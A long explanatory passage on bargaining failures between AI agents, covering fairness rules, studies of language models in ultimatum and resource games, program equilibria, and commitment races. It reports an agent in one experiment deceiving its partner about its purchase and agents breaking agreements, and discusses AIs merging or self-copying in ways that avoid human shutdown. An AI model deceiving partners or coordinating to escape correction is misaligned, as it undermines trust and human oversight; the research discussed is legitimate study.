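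The cost of flexibility is that others can exploit it. A second player that accepts either concert will end up at Bach with a payoff of 1 if the first player accepts only Bach. That is better than nothing, so adding a rule to the list does no harm against a stubborn opponent. But a company that expects to meet flexible agents does best to deploy a stubborn one that insists on its favourite rule, and if both companies do this, their agents fail to agree. (Agents that can bind themselves in advance face a similar danger.)

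Stastny and colleagues prove that better design cannot entirely remove this trade-off. Suppose each player follows an equilibrium strategy, the first player's leading to Bach and the second's to Stravinsky. In the Bach equilibrium, the second player gets 1 and cannot gain by switching strategies, so its Stravinsky strategy also averages at most 1 against this first player. By the same argument, the first player averages at most 2. However well they handle the clash, both do worse than they could with a shared coin, which would give the first player an average of 3 and the second 1.5. An agent designed to beat these limits is no longer playing an equilibrium strategy, which leaves it open to exploitation. The proof still applies if the agents can exchange messages that both understand.

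In the experiments, both agents had an accurate model of the game and knew each other's payoffs. Real bargainers often have reason to hide their payoffs, which makes step 2 much harder. An agent that doesn't know what the other wants may be unable to tell a different idea of fairness from greed, and a greedy agent could exploit this by pretending to follow a fair rule. The researchers also wrote the lists of rules and the switching procedure by hand. They suggest that future agents might instead discuss which principles to adopt, and that some disagreements will be about beliefs rather than welfare functions.

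### Do language models favour different splits?

Language models can discuss principles, but their makers rarely choose a welfare function for them. If training gives models different ideas of a fair split, companies could end up with incompatible agents without intending to.

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) used the Ultimatum Game to look for such differences. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A proposer who expects a purely self-interested partner should offer almost nothing, but people typically offer 40 to 50 per cent. Araujo and Uhlig asked six models what they would offer and, separately, what minimum share they would accept. They varied the sum from $10 to $10,000 and whether each player was a person or an AI, which determined whether the model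 was advising someone or deciding for itself.

| Model | Average share offered | Average minimum accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini's average offer is below the average minimum of every other model, and Mistral's minimum is above the average offers of four models. Many proposals might fail if the models played each other, but Araujo and Uhlig did not test this. The averages also combine conditions with very different results. The larger Llama model's offers averaged about 72 percentage points lower when it was advising a person than when it was deciding for itself. Five of the six models were small enough to run on a consumer notebook, so the results may not apply to the leading models.

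An offer in this game also reflects both an idea of fairness and a guess about what the other side will accept. In many of their written explanations, the models described rejection as the main danger and recommended a generous offer to avoid it. GPT-5 mini instead wrote that a rational responder would accept anything above zero. Two models could disagree in this way about how the other player will behave while sharing the same view of what is fair. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations may not reveal how a model reached its offer.

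In the Dictator Game, the second player cannot reject the offer, so the first player doesn't have to guess what the other will accept. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), models often showed a strong preference for fair divisions, although an equal split can also be a low-effort habit. Their behaviour depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, so two companies could get different standards of fairness from the same model.

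There is also evidence that models from different developers favour the same kind of split. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide sets of objects "fairly" among people who valued them differently. All three prioritised total value, reaching 92 to 94 per cent of the maximum. They did much worse on a test of envy, which an allocation passes if nobody would prefer another person's bundle, with one item removed, to their own. On a scale where 100 per cent is a pass, GPT-4o and Claude averaged about 35 per cent and Gemini 17. An algorithm that maximises the Nash function scored 100 per cent on this test and still reached 86 per cent of the maximum total value.

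These were older models with no stake in the result, and the researchers told them to answer without showing any reasoning. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked a broad set of models to judge fairness in the first person, as somebody affected by the division. The models tended to prefer stricter fairness constraints than people did, but they were also more self-interested. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since a judge and a claimant may see the same division differently, but a bargaining agent is closer to the claimant.

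A developer can influence which rule a model follows by stating it precisely. When Cookson and colleagues asked for allocations that passed the envy test, the models did better but still gave up some fairness for a higher total. GPT-4o and Gemini, but not Claude, stopped doing this when the researchers presented the task as a mathematical puzzle, without mentioning fairness or the allocation of goods.

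Differences between rules matter only when the rules lead to different outcomes. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of AI safety scenarios based on six standard games, found that the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash functions select the same outcomes in 90 per cent of its scenarios and differ only in versions of Chicken. This is encouraging, but the figure depends on which games the designers included and doesn't show how often commercial deals resemble the asymmetric concert game. Models scored on average 6 percentage points lower in cross-play than in self-play, a much smaller loss than Stastny and colleagues found between agents with different rules. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), mixed pairs even did better than matched ones when their goals conflicted strongly. None of these studies trained two language models on opposing welfare functions and then had them bargain,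 so none directly tests whether the 2021 result carries over.

Informed agents can also fail to reach a deal because one of them uses the facts poorly, rather than because they disagree about fairness. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of the model Qwen3-Next-80B represent three groups choosing among four plans, two of which benefited everyone. The proposer could see all the payoffs and knew that any group could veto its offer, yet it offered a plan that benefited everyone in only 6 of 60 games. Choosing at random would have done so about half the time. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, which it could have worked out from the payoffs, the number rose to 31. The voters approved every plan that helped all three groups, and the group that stood to lose vetoed every other plan.

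### Bargaining in different languages

A model might also apply different standards in different languages, because it learned each language from different texts. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 4,320 games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati, each between two different models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All four models were old by then; the newest were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

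The clearest differences appeared in a version of the Ultimatum Game that allowed several rounds of talk. First offers averaged 38.0 in Punjabi, against 43.3 in English, 43.2 in Gujarati and 45.1 in Hindi. Players accepted 93.1 per cent of proposals in English but only 86.7 per cent in Punjabi and 84.4 per cent in Gujarati. Lower offers may explain the lower acceptance rate in Punjabi but not in Gujarati, where the average first offer was almost the same as in English. The models may have applied a stricter standard in Gujarati, or they may have had a weaker command of the language.

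The effects did not extend to every kind of bargaining. When the models haggled over a price, they agreed at least 97 per cent of the time in all four languages, with no significant difference in how they split the gains. When they exchanged resources, they traded more in the three Indian languages than in English but ended up with similar payoffs.

The comparison with English is flawed because the researchers told the models to speak and bargain only in the chosen language when it was an Indian one, but gave no such instruction for English. Some of the difference could therefore come from the instruction. The instruction can't explain why Punjabi offers were lower than Hindi and Gujarati ones, and that difference persisted when the researchers reworded it or wrote it in the language itself. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) has a similar problem. Its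 Arabic and Chinese prompts described the players' objective differently from the others, so the paper does not treat the differences it found as evidence of a linguistic or cultural cause. In Sinha and colleagues' games, both sides always bargained in the same language, so the results don't show what happens when an agent working in Punjabi meets one working in English.

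## Why can agents that make binding commitments still clash?

Two programs that have settled on a fair price still have to keep their agreement. Suppose the press programs agree on 65, and the seller has to ship the press at the same moment as the buyer sends the money. The press is worth 50 to the seller and 80 to the buyer. Compared with no sale, they stand to gain or lose these amounts:

| | Buyer pays | Buyer keeps the money |
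|---|---|---|
| Seller ships | Seller 15, buyer 15 | Seller −50, buyer 80 |
| Seller keeps the press | Seller 65, buyer −65 | Seller 0, buyer 0 |

Whatever the other does, the seller's program gains 50 by keeping the press and the buyer's program gains 65 by keeping the money. The sale has therefore become a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both programs cheat and each ends with 0 instead of 15.

Non-binding promises don't help here. Talk was enough for the two hunters in the Stag Hunt because each wants to go for the stag if the other will. But the seller's program gains 50 by keeping the press even if it believes the buyer's promise to pay. Binding only one side doesn't help either, because if the seller must ship, the buyer gets 80 by not paying. Each side needs a promise that binds it only if the other side has made the same promise.

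The same problem can cause wars. In an example from an online discussion of cooperation between AIs, countries A and B both know that A would win a war with probability 0.9 and that fighting would cost each of them a trillion dollars. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over B on nine of the numbers. But if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway. That would raise B's overall chance of being taken over to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, so B may prefer to fight straight away. Clifton gives another version in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI roughly as capable as people at most tasks.) A country that expects its rival to become much stronger may attack now, though the rival would rather commit to paying compensation later if it could.

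### Promises written in code

Software can make a promise that depends on the other side's promise. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. In the sale of the press, both principals could submit a program that carries out its principal's side of the sale if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise does nothing.

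If both principals submit this program, the texts match, the sale goes through and each side gains 15. If the seller's principal submits anything else, the buyer's program keeps the money and the seller gets at most 0. Neither principal can gain by switching programs, so the pair is an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz called a *program equilibrium*. The equilibrium holds even if the two sides will never meet again. The programs only need to compare texts, so they don't have to predict each other's behaviour.

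Tennenholtz proved a more general result, which *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* summarises. Even in a game played only once, programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure alone. He allowed only programs without loops, which always finish. The later paper allows programs of any kind and reduces the players' payoffs according to how long their programs take to compute.

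*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) points out that requiring an exact match is fragile. One extra space in the text would stop the sale, and two firms that wrote their programs separately would almost never produce the same text. The paper instead proposes the program described earlier, which usually simulates its opponent and copies what it does, so it can cooperate with programs that have different code. Other researchers have designed programs that look for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate.

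### Cheap coordination and merged goals

Some writers expect AIs to do much more than keep contracts. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs with two companies that want to work together. The companies can trade, which means bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing some deals because each lacks information the other has. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these problems but adds others, because the people who run a merged company may serve themselves instead of its owners. Dai suggested that merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies, because two AIs could build a third to pursue a combination of their goals, and it would not need any interests of its own.

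Participants in later online discussions sketched how this could work. The two AIs would agree on a design, build the new system at a site both could monitor, gradually transfer their resources to it, and then shut down. They could arrange the transfer so that any departure from the plan helped the other side, which would remove the incentive to cheat partway through.

Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, where he expected AIs to coordinate more easily than people and on a larger scale. In the comments on the post, he gave a general reason that doesn't depend on AIs merging. AI designers can explore a far wider range of possible minds than evolution could. Some of those minds will be much better at coordinating than human ones, and competition will favour them. Dai thought this created a problem for safety, because an AI that lets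 people shut it down or change it may be unable to merge with one that doesn't, and so may lose out to AIs that can merge freely.

Another participant objected that an AI that runs on a neural network may not have a distinct set of goals that anyone could extract and combine. Dai replied that AIs with separable goals would then outcompete the others. Someone else pointed out that a person who breaks an agreement has a body and is fairly easy to find and punish, whereas a program might copy itself to another part of the world.

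One commenter thought that people mostly fail to cooperate because they can't decide how to split the benefits, but Dai thought that enforcing deals was usually the bigger problem. For example, everyone in a large company might gain if they all stopped shirking and fighting over territory, but nobody can enforce an agreement to stop.

Dai may be right about people, but AIs that could enforce their agreements would still have to agree on how to split the gains, even if they merged. In the concert game, Bach gives the players 4 and 1, and Stravinsky gives them 2 each. Suppose a merged agent gives the first player's payoff a weight of *w* and the second player's a weight of 1 − *w*. It values Bach at 4*w* + (1 − *w*), or 1 + 3*w*, and Stravinsky at 2, so it chooses Bach whenever *w* is above 1/3. The first player wants *w* to be above 1/3 and the second wants it below, so they have the same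 dispute as before and could refuse to merge over it.

DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) distinguishes bargaining problems from the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents want to move to the same better outcome, and greater capabilities can give them the means. In a bargaining problem, the obstacle is another agent that wants a different outcome and may be just as capable. According to a 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, the ability to make credible commitments would let two AIs each cooperate on condition that the other does too, but it might also let each lock in demands that the other can't meet.

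### Dividing ten

Suppose two programs have to divide 10. Each can either bind itself to a demand of 6 without knowing what the other has done, or check first whether the other has made a demand. A program that checks and finds a demand of 6 takes the remaining 4. If both check first, neither finds a demand, and they haggle until they have spent 2 on fees, which leaves 4 each. If both demand 6, the demands add up to 12 and both get nothing.

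A program that looks first therefore secures 4. Let *p* be the probability that the other program looks first and so yields. A program that binds itself to 6 then earns 6*p* on average, which is more than 4 if *p* is above 2/3.

Suppose each program estimates *p* at 0.7. Each expects 4.2 from committing, so both commit and both get nothing. If both had estimated 0.6, each would have expected only 3.6 from committing, so both would have looked first and received 4. The programs clashed because they had to choose without knowing each other's choice. This could happen without a misread message, a lie or a hidden fact about the 10, and even though both commitments worked as their makers intended.

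Capable agents can still end up with an outcome that hurts them both. DiGiovanni explains this by distinguishing choices that are best *ex ante*, given what the agent knew at the time, from choices that are best *ex post*, given what happened. Each program made the best choice ex ante, for an expected gain of 0.2, but another choice would have been better ex post.

The threshold depends on how bad a clash would be. If a clash left each program with −5 instead of 0, committing would be worth 6*p* − 5(1 − *p*). That is above 4 only if *p* is above 9/11, or about 0.82, so two programs with estimates of 0.7 would both look first. DiGiovanni also expects aggressive demands to be the exception, because a narrower range of agents will accept them than will accept fair ones, which makes them riskier. But he doesn't think anyone can be confident that every powerful AI will find the risk too high.

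### Commitment races

Because committing first is an advantage, agents can end up racing to commit. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considered agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless it worries about its reputation, because by then giving in has better consequences. In a game of Chicken between two such agents, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but they crash if both do so before noticing what the other has done.

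An agent's position in this race depends on whether it has learned of the other agent's commitment when it makes its own, not on clock time. It might learn of that commitment by predicting the other agent, without receiving a message. An agent could therefore lose by thinking too carefully about its opponent too early. Kokotajlo argues that agents as a group would benefit from learning more before they commit, but that each one benefits from committing sooner.

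In one example, two AGIs think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

For example, suppose two agents are dividing 10, and the second has no use for more than 6. The Nash rule gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the first 6.25 and the second 3.75, the same fraction of the most each could have got (10 and 6). If the first agent follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second follows Nash, they demand 11.25 in total. Each demands only what its own rule allows, but the other sees this as an attempt to take more than a fair share. This is the normative disagreement described earlier, and the agents' commitments to punish make it much more damaging.

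Kokotajlo answered the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people by arguing that people can't bind themselves nearly as easily as an AI that can edit its own code. He had a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asked readers to imagine what would have happened if she could have committed to it. He also noted that people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where no authority can stop them. When he considered the suggestion that an AI foolish enough to rush into commitments would be too foolish to be dangerous, he said only that he hoped so. He described his claims as weakly held and was not certain that the problem is big.

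*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence, disputes that there is any rush. On its account, an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided that it avoids examining the other agent until it has committed. The post also proposes making punishment proportionate. Suppose each side demands 51 per cent of a pie. Each then cuts the other down to the 49 per cent it had left for it, and destroys a further half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If *x* is the share that each side ends with,

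*x* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*)

which gives 47. Both lose a little, and the dispute goes no further.

The rule is much harsher when the demands are further apart. If both programs in the division of 10 demanded 6 and punished in this way, each would end with 2 instead of nothing. This makes committing more attractive, because it would now be worth 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is above 4 whenever *p* is above 1/2, rather than only above 2/3. Clashes could therefore become milder but more frequent, at least if a program that looks first still settles for 4.

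Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. An agent might benefit from adding an exception and yielding to any opponent that had locked in its demand before learning of the exception. But if agents do this, locking in a high demand early helps again, and the race may return. One reader was more hopeful. If most stubborn opponents turn out to have been created by agents trying to exploit this leniency, the reader argued, others will learn to refuse such opponents even at some loss to themselves, and stubbornness will no longer help.

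Another proposed solution is for agents to be *updateless*, meaning they follow whatever policy would have looked best before they learned certain facts. Such an agent doesn't need to rush to commit, because it can decide later to do what a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. DiGiovanni grants that this may prevent commitments that overlook something obvious. But two updateless agents would each disregard the other's demand, since taking it into account would weaken their own position. This would put them in the same situation as the two programs that committed without looking.

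### Three ways to avoid the clash

In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni asks why two AIs, Alice and Bob, would ever make incompatible demands if they could bind themselves in any way and private information posed no problem. He examines three ways they might try to guarantee compatible demands.

Suppose Alice has registered her program on a trusted server. Bob could wait to read it before choosing his own, then make a compatible demand. But Alice can foresee this and add a clause that demands more if Bob accessed the server first. If Bob looked, he probably did so to adapt, so he is more likely to give way. Even without such a clause, Alice could watch the server and lock in a high demand once Bob had read her program. Bob can therefore read first and accept a worse but certain payoff of 4, or commit without reading and risk conflict for a possible 6.

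**Adjust the demand if it clashes.** Bob could instead choose his program without looking, and give it a rule to lower its demand if the two programs' demands turn out to be incompatible. He might ask for 6, for example, and fall back to 4. But then Alice gains by demanding 6 from any program with that rule. If Bob expects her to do so, he may prefer a program that won't back down. (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study a safer kind of conditional program in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024).)

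Two identical programs with identical information will make the same choice. If Bob knew that Alice was his exact copy, he would know that she would demand 6 if he did, so he would ask for 5. Agents that reason in similar enough ways might coordinate like this without communicating. But sharing a general theory of how to make decisions isn't enough, because they might still model the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts in their calculations.

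DiGiovanni doubts that capable agents will converge on the most effective way to bargain, as they might on the best way to factorise a number. How well a bargaining method works depends on whom an agent meets, as it did for the stubborn and flexible agents in the concert game. AIs that have dealt with different partners, or expect to, could therefore settle on different methods.

He makes a similar reply to the common suggestion that an agent should commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. This works if nearly everyone does it and means the same thing by "fair", or if the other agent chooses its policy in response. But an agent that commits to a fair demand to avoid exploitation has deliberately not adapted to its opponent, and the opponent may have decided not to adapt either.

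DiGiovanni claims only that none of the three methods is guaranteed to work. He thinks it is probably neither inevitable nor rational for agents to make incompatible demands or to risk a costly conflict. In the 2023 post, he expected smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole.

### Can agents predict each other well enough?

Much of this depends on the two programs being wrong about each other. Each put the chance that the other would yield at 0.7, but the other was certain to commit. Standard game theory rules out such errors by assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to what the others actually do. The division of 10 has an equilibrium in which one program commits and the other looks, and another with the roles reversed. In a third, each program commits with probability 1/3, so they clash one time in nine. If rational agents always reached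 one of these equilibria, two programs would never both commit with certainty.

DiGiovanni thinks this assumption is too strong for AI bargaining, mainly because agents have a reason not to learn what they would need to know. If a program finds out that its opponent has committed to 6, its best reply gets it only 4. By staying ignorant, it keeps a chance of 6. He knows of no standard argument for expecting equilibrium that takes this incentive into account.

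In some formal results, including a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about players who meet repeatedly, rational agents learn to predict each other from experience. Critics could cite such results against DiGiovanni, who answers that an agent's record may be a poor guide to the case at hand. Bob's past choices reflected what he then believed about other agents, and he has since revised those beliefs. His earlier deals may also have had much lower stakes, or taken place where courts could step in. It is unclear how Alice should extrapolate from them to a single negotiation with enormous stakes.

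Agents might also predict each other by introspection, with each asking what it would do in the other's place. DiGiovanni thinks it more realistic that there are several clusters of rational agents, whose members can predict one another accurately but can't predict outsiders. He quotes the economist David Pearce's 1984 point that putting yourself in the other player's position tells you what they will do only if they have just one rational choice. In the division of 10, an agent could reasonably commit or look, depending on its beliefs.

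A third defence is that people's observed behaviour is close to equilibrium. DiGiovanni rejects this because people routinely depart from equilibrium, even in games with far fewer strategies than AIs would have if they could write any conditional commitment.

DiGiovanni recommends treating each agent as an individual making a decision under uncertainty, and then asking which beliefs it might plausibly hold about the others. This approach avoids an unrealistic assumption but predicts much less. Equilibrium theory at least narrows down the outcomes, whereas almost any result in the division of 10 is possible under some pair of estimates. The argument therefore explains how a clash could occur, but not how often to expect one. That would depend on what real systems believe about each other, which DiGiovanni does not measure.

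### When capable agents would still fight

Clifton's article in Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022) places these failures in a wider scheme. He argues informally that, apart from a few implausible cases, rational agents can end up in costly conflict (his term for bargaining failure) for only three reasons: they have private information that they don't disclose, they can't commit to a peaceful settlement, or they fail to coordinate on one.

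Conditional commitments and verified disclosure could in principle deal with the first two. Clifton gives several reasons why AGIs might lack these tools when they need them. An AGI might have to design a more transparent successor before others could trust it, and the time this took could leave it at a serious disadvantage. AGIs might also be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect each other's workings. And some facts may be too complex to disclose. If rivals can learn how willing a civilisation is to fight only by running resource-intensive simulations of it, they may never be sure.

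Better tools would not remove the third cause, because agents will sometimes have to commit without knowing what others have committed to, however credible their commitments are. Partial progress could do harm, because an agent whose threats have become more credible may make more of them and then have to carry some of them out. This is one reason Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, treats bargaining as a distinct skill that does not come automatically with intelligence. He lists incompatible hawkish commitments among the causes of conflict between competent agents, along with different notions of fairness and false beliefs about the other side.

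So far a conflict has been bad for everyone in it. Clifton also considers agents for which it is not. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent forever than accept anything but its preferred settlement. A spiteful agent values its opponent's losses. Suppose, in a constructed case, that an agent dividing 10 subtracts *s* for every unit the other receives. A share of *x* is then worth *x* − *s*(10 − *x*) to it, and it prefers a deal to a conflict that leaves both with nothing only if

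*x* > 10*s*/(1 + *s*)

When *s* is 0.5, two such agents each need more than 3.33, so they can still agree on any split that gives each of them between 3.33 and 6.67. When *s* is 1, each needs more than 5, so no deal is possible.

Clifton thinks preferences this extreme are unlikely, but milder ones still shrink the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes each of the other causes of conflict more dangerous. Developers could produce such preferences by accident if they select agents for how well they do relative to their opponents, because an agent can then improve its score by giving up some of its own payoff to reduce its opponent's by more.

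## Where does understanding break down when language models negotiate?

Agents that reason perfectly can still clash over commitments, but language models often fail at an earlier stage, because they misread a proposal or lose track of a plan they have just accepted. In 1991 the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people guard against such failures through *grounding*, which means working together to establish that a message has been understood well enough for the purpose at hand.

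Grounding requires much less than common knowledge. Suppose the buyer's program offers 68 for a printing press, and the seller's program replies, "68 including tax, to arrive on 12 March." The buyer's program can compare the reply with the terms it intended and correct any difference before the press ships. Neither program can be certain that its last message arrived, but both have enough evidence to go ahead.

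Negotiators revise their proposals as they talk, so each has to remember which version they settled on and then act on it. Researchers call this *dynamic* grounding, as opposed to *static* grounding, which connects words to things that stay the same, such as the cells of a map.

### A game about shared resources

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins tested dynamic grounding with a game in which two agents buy resources from the same pool, for example 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each agent has a budget of 18 and may buy at most two kinds of resource. A unit costs 1, 1.5 or 3. Agents earn points only by completing projects, and each has three private projects with different requirements. In one game, the first agent's best project needed 5 wood and 1 stone, the second agent's needed 1 wood and 5 stone, and each was worth 9 points.

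Before buying, each agent can send up to five nonbinding messages. Each also writes private notes that its partner can't see. The two then buy at the same time. If their combined order for any resource exceeds the supply, both get nothing, which the researchers call an overdraw. A game has four rounds, and after each round the agents see what the other bought but not what it earned. The researchers argue that a pair needs at least three messages to plan a round: one agent states its projects, the other proposes a plan that fits both agents' projects, and the first checks and confirms it.

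The researchers use the ratio *M*/*C* to measure how compatible the agents' goals are. *M* is the most the two can earn together, and *C* is the sum of what each could earn with the pool to itself. When the ratio is 1, both can have their best result at once. In the game with the 9-point projects, either agent alone could run its best project twice and earn 18, so *C* is 36. Together they can earn at most 19, so *M*/*C* is about 0.53.

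Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games, or 2,880 rounds, against copies of themselves and against each other, with ratios of about 0.5, 0.8 and 1. To make sure the puzzles were not too hard, the researchers kept only those that every model had solved alone, in a single attempt, with both sides' projects in view. This shows that each model could do the arithmetic, though not that it would solve the same puzzle every time.

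Pairs still overdrew in 15.7 per cent of rounds. The rate was 24.7 per cent when goals conflicted most and 6.9 per cent when they were fully compatible. Most pairs could coordinate some of the time, since 81.7 per cent of games included at least one round with the highest possible total.

That total is a utilitarian standard, but the agents were told to maximise their own rewards. In the game with the 9-point projects, the highest total of 19 gives one agent 12 and the other 7. A plan that gives each agent 9 counts as a miss, although it is Pareto-optimal. Overdraws are better evidence of bargaining failure, because both agents end with nothing when many plans would have rewarded both.

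### What talk and openness can fix

Models achieved much better joint results when they could talk. Yao and colleagues ran some games without messages, using only pairs of the same model, and measured *joint efficiency*, which is the pair's total as a share of the highest possible total. Talk raised average joint efficiency from 18.0 to 63.2 per cent where goals conflicted most, from 29.0 to 75.3 per cent at the middle level of conflict, and from 56.8 to 87.2 per cent where goals were compatible.

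The agents always shared an interest in avoiding an overdraw, so the theoretical prediction that cheap talk carries little information between parties with opposed interests did not fully apply. An agent that intends to buy 6 stone gains by saying so, because this helps its partner stay within the remaining 4. Messages helped even when goals were fully compatible, since there were often several good plans and the agents had to pick the same one.

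The researchers then tested whether secrecy caused the remaining losses. In 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, they showed both agents all six projects before the conversation began.

| Measure | Projects private | All projects shown |
|---|---|---|
| Joint efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with an overdraw | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Rounds with the highest possible total | 52.9% | 50.0% |
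| Rounds with mismatched beliefs | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with a broken agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Poor plans repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |

The agents almost stopped misunderstanding each other's needs, and they wasted less. But they did not reach the best total any more often than before, and they broke promises almost as often. They also became more likely to settle on an early plan and repeat it, even when a better one was available.

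This test covered only one pair of models. Yao and colleagues call it the weakest mixed pair under strong conflict, but Qwen paired with Sonnet scored lower in their own results. In a separate trial of 12 games, they also revealed how each agent's rewards worked, and pairs reached the best total in 64.6 per cent of rounds. Twelve games are too few to tell whether more information would close the gap.

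### Four ways to lose a shared plan

Yao and colleagues identify four recurrent failures. The first is a lack of shared history. In the first round of one game, an agent said that "project_c" needed 2 stone, and its partner replied that it needed 5 gold and 1 wood. Both were right, because each had a different project with that name. Neither realised this, and they never agreed on what was feasible.

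Experience with a partner can clear up such confusion. In half of the games, the researchers wiped one agent's memory after every round. This lowered the share of rounds with the best total by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen pairs and 6.3 points for GPT-5 mini pairs. Sonnet pairs did slightly better with the wipes. They also used all five messages more often than the others, which may have helped them make up for the lost memory.

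Memory can also do harm, because agents anchor on early proposals and old plans. Qwen once proposed to take 6 of the 10 stone and leave 4 for Sonnet. Sonnet wrote in its private notes that it could do better with more, but that its partner seemed "set on 6 stone", and it accepted without asking. In games where the projects stayed the same, 339 rounds had no overdraw but fell short of the best total, and pairs repeated the same purchases after 29.2 per cent of them. They almost never did so after an overdraw, which is a more obvious failure.

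Agents also split resources equally as a shortcut. In one exchange, both agents wanted 6 of the 10 stone. One explained that 6 would let it run a project twice for 18 points, but they then agreed on 5 each. Five stone were enough for only one run, so that agent gave up half of the 18 points. The pair never compared the other plans open to them. Agents asked for identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and about half of those rounds fell short of the best total. This behaviour was rarer when both sides' projects were visible, which suggests that the agents often chose equal shares instead of finding out what each needed.

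The fourth failure occurs between the agreement and the purchase. Yao and colleagues call it a failure of *referential binding*, meaning that the agent doesn't keep the words of the agreement tied to particular quantities and to its own next action. In the game with the 9-point projects, one agent proposed to buy 2 stone and 8 wood and leave 8 stone and 2 wood for its partner. The partner agreed and ordered its share. The proposer then worked out its purchase from scratch, without mentioning the plan in its notes, and ordered 2 stone and 10 wood. Together they had ordered 12 wood from a pool of 10, so both got nothing instead of 9 points each.

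The deal in which Sonnet accepted 4 stone ended the same way. After Sonnet placed its order, Qwen said it would buy all 10 stone and that Sonnet could use "the remaining stone". There was no remaining stone, and both got nothing.

### Forgetting or cheating?

Both of these agents broke their agreements after their partners had already ordered, so they were bound to hurt themselves. A selfish agent that kept the deal in mind would have stuck to it. In another game the breach looks more deliberate. An agent complained in its private notes that its partner had lied about its purchases and could not be trusted. It then told the partner it was leaning towards fibre, but bought 9 of the 10 units of silicon. The partner bought 5, and again both got nothing.

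The label "broken agreement" covers both forgetting a deal and cheating on it, and Yao and colleagues leave separating the two to future work. The distinction matters because an agent that forgets needs a reminder, while one that cheats needs an incentive to keep the deal.

A language model assigned the labels for broken agreements and mismatched beliefs. People also labelled 40 of the rounds, and their agreement with the model was measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.53 for mismatched beliefs, 0.63 for broken agreements and only 0.30 for a third label, recovery from a misunderstanding. Errors of this size are unlikely to explain the fall in mismatched beliefs from 37.5 to 1.0 per cent, but they could hide a modest change in broken agreements. The overdraws and points came directly from the game, so labelling errors don't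 affect them.

None of the three models was a flagship when the study appeared in May 2026, and the study had no human pairs for comparison. The limit of five messages per agent was also tight, although two of the three models often stopped before reaching it.

### Failures between agents that want the same thing

In a negotiation, it is hard to tell whether an agent misunderstood or chose to hold out. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving both players the same goal. In one task, each player sees a different position from the same chess game, and they must work out which came earlier. In another, one player describes a photograph and the other picks it out from six.

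Each player could use 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), which the researchers divided equally over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. More turns should never hurt, because players can split the messages from a good two-turn conversation into shorter ones, and should often help, because a player can ask about whatever is still unclear.

Extra turns mostly didn't help. In a task that required answering questions about two pictures, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with step-by-step reasoning switched on, fell from 61.5 per cent correct with two turns to 58.8 per cent with 16. Without that reasoning, it rose from 53.2 to 59.3 per cent, so private reasoning and asking questions may partly substitute for each other. In the photograph task, every model got worse as the number of turns grew. The players tended to answer too early. Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on average.

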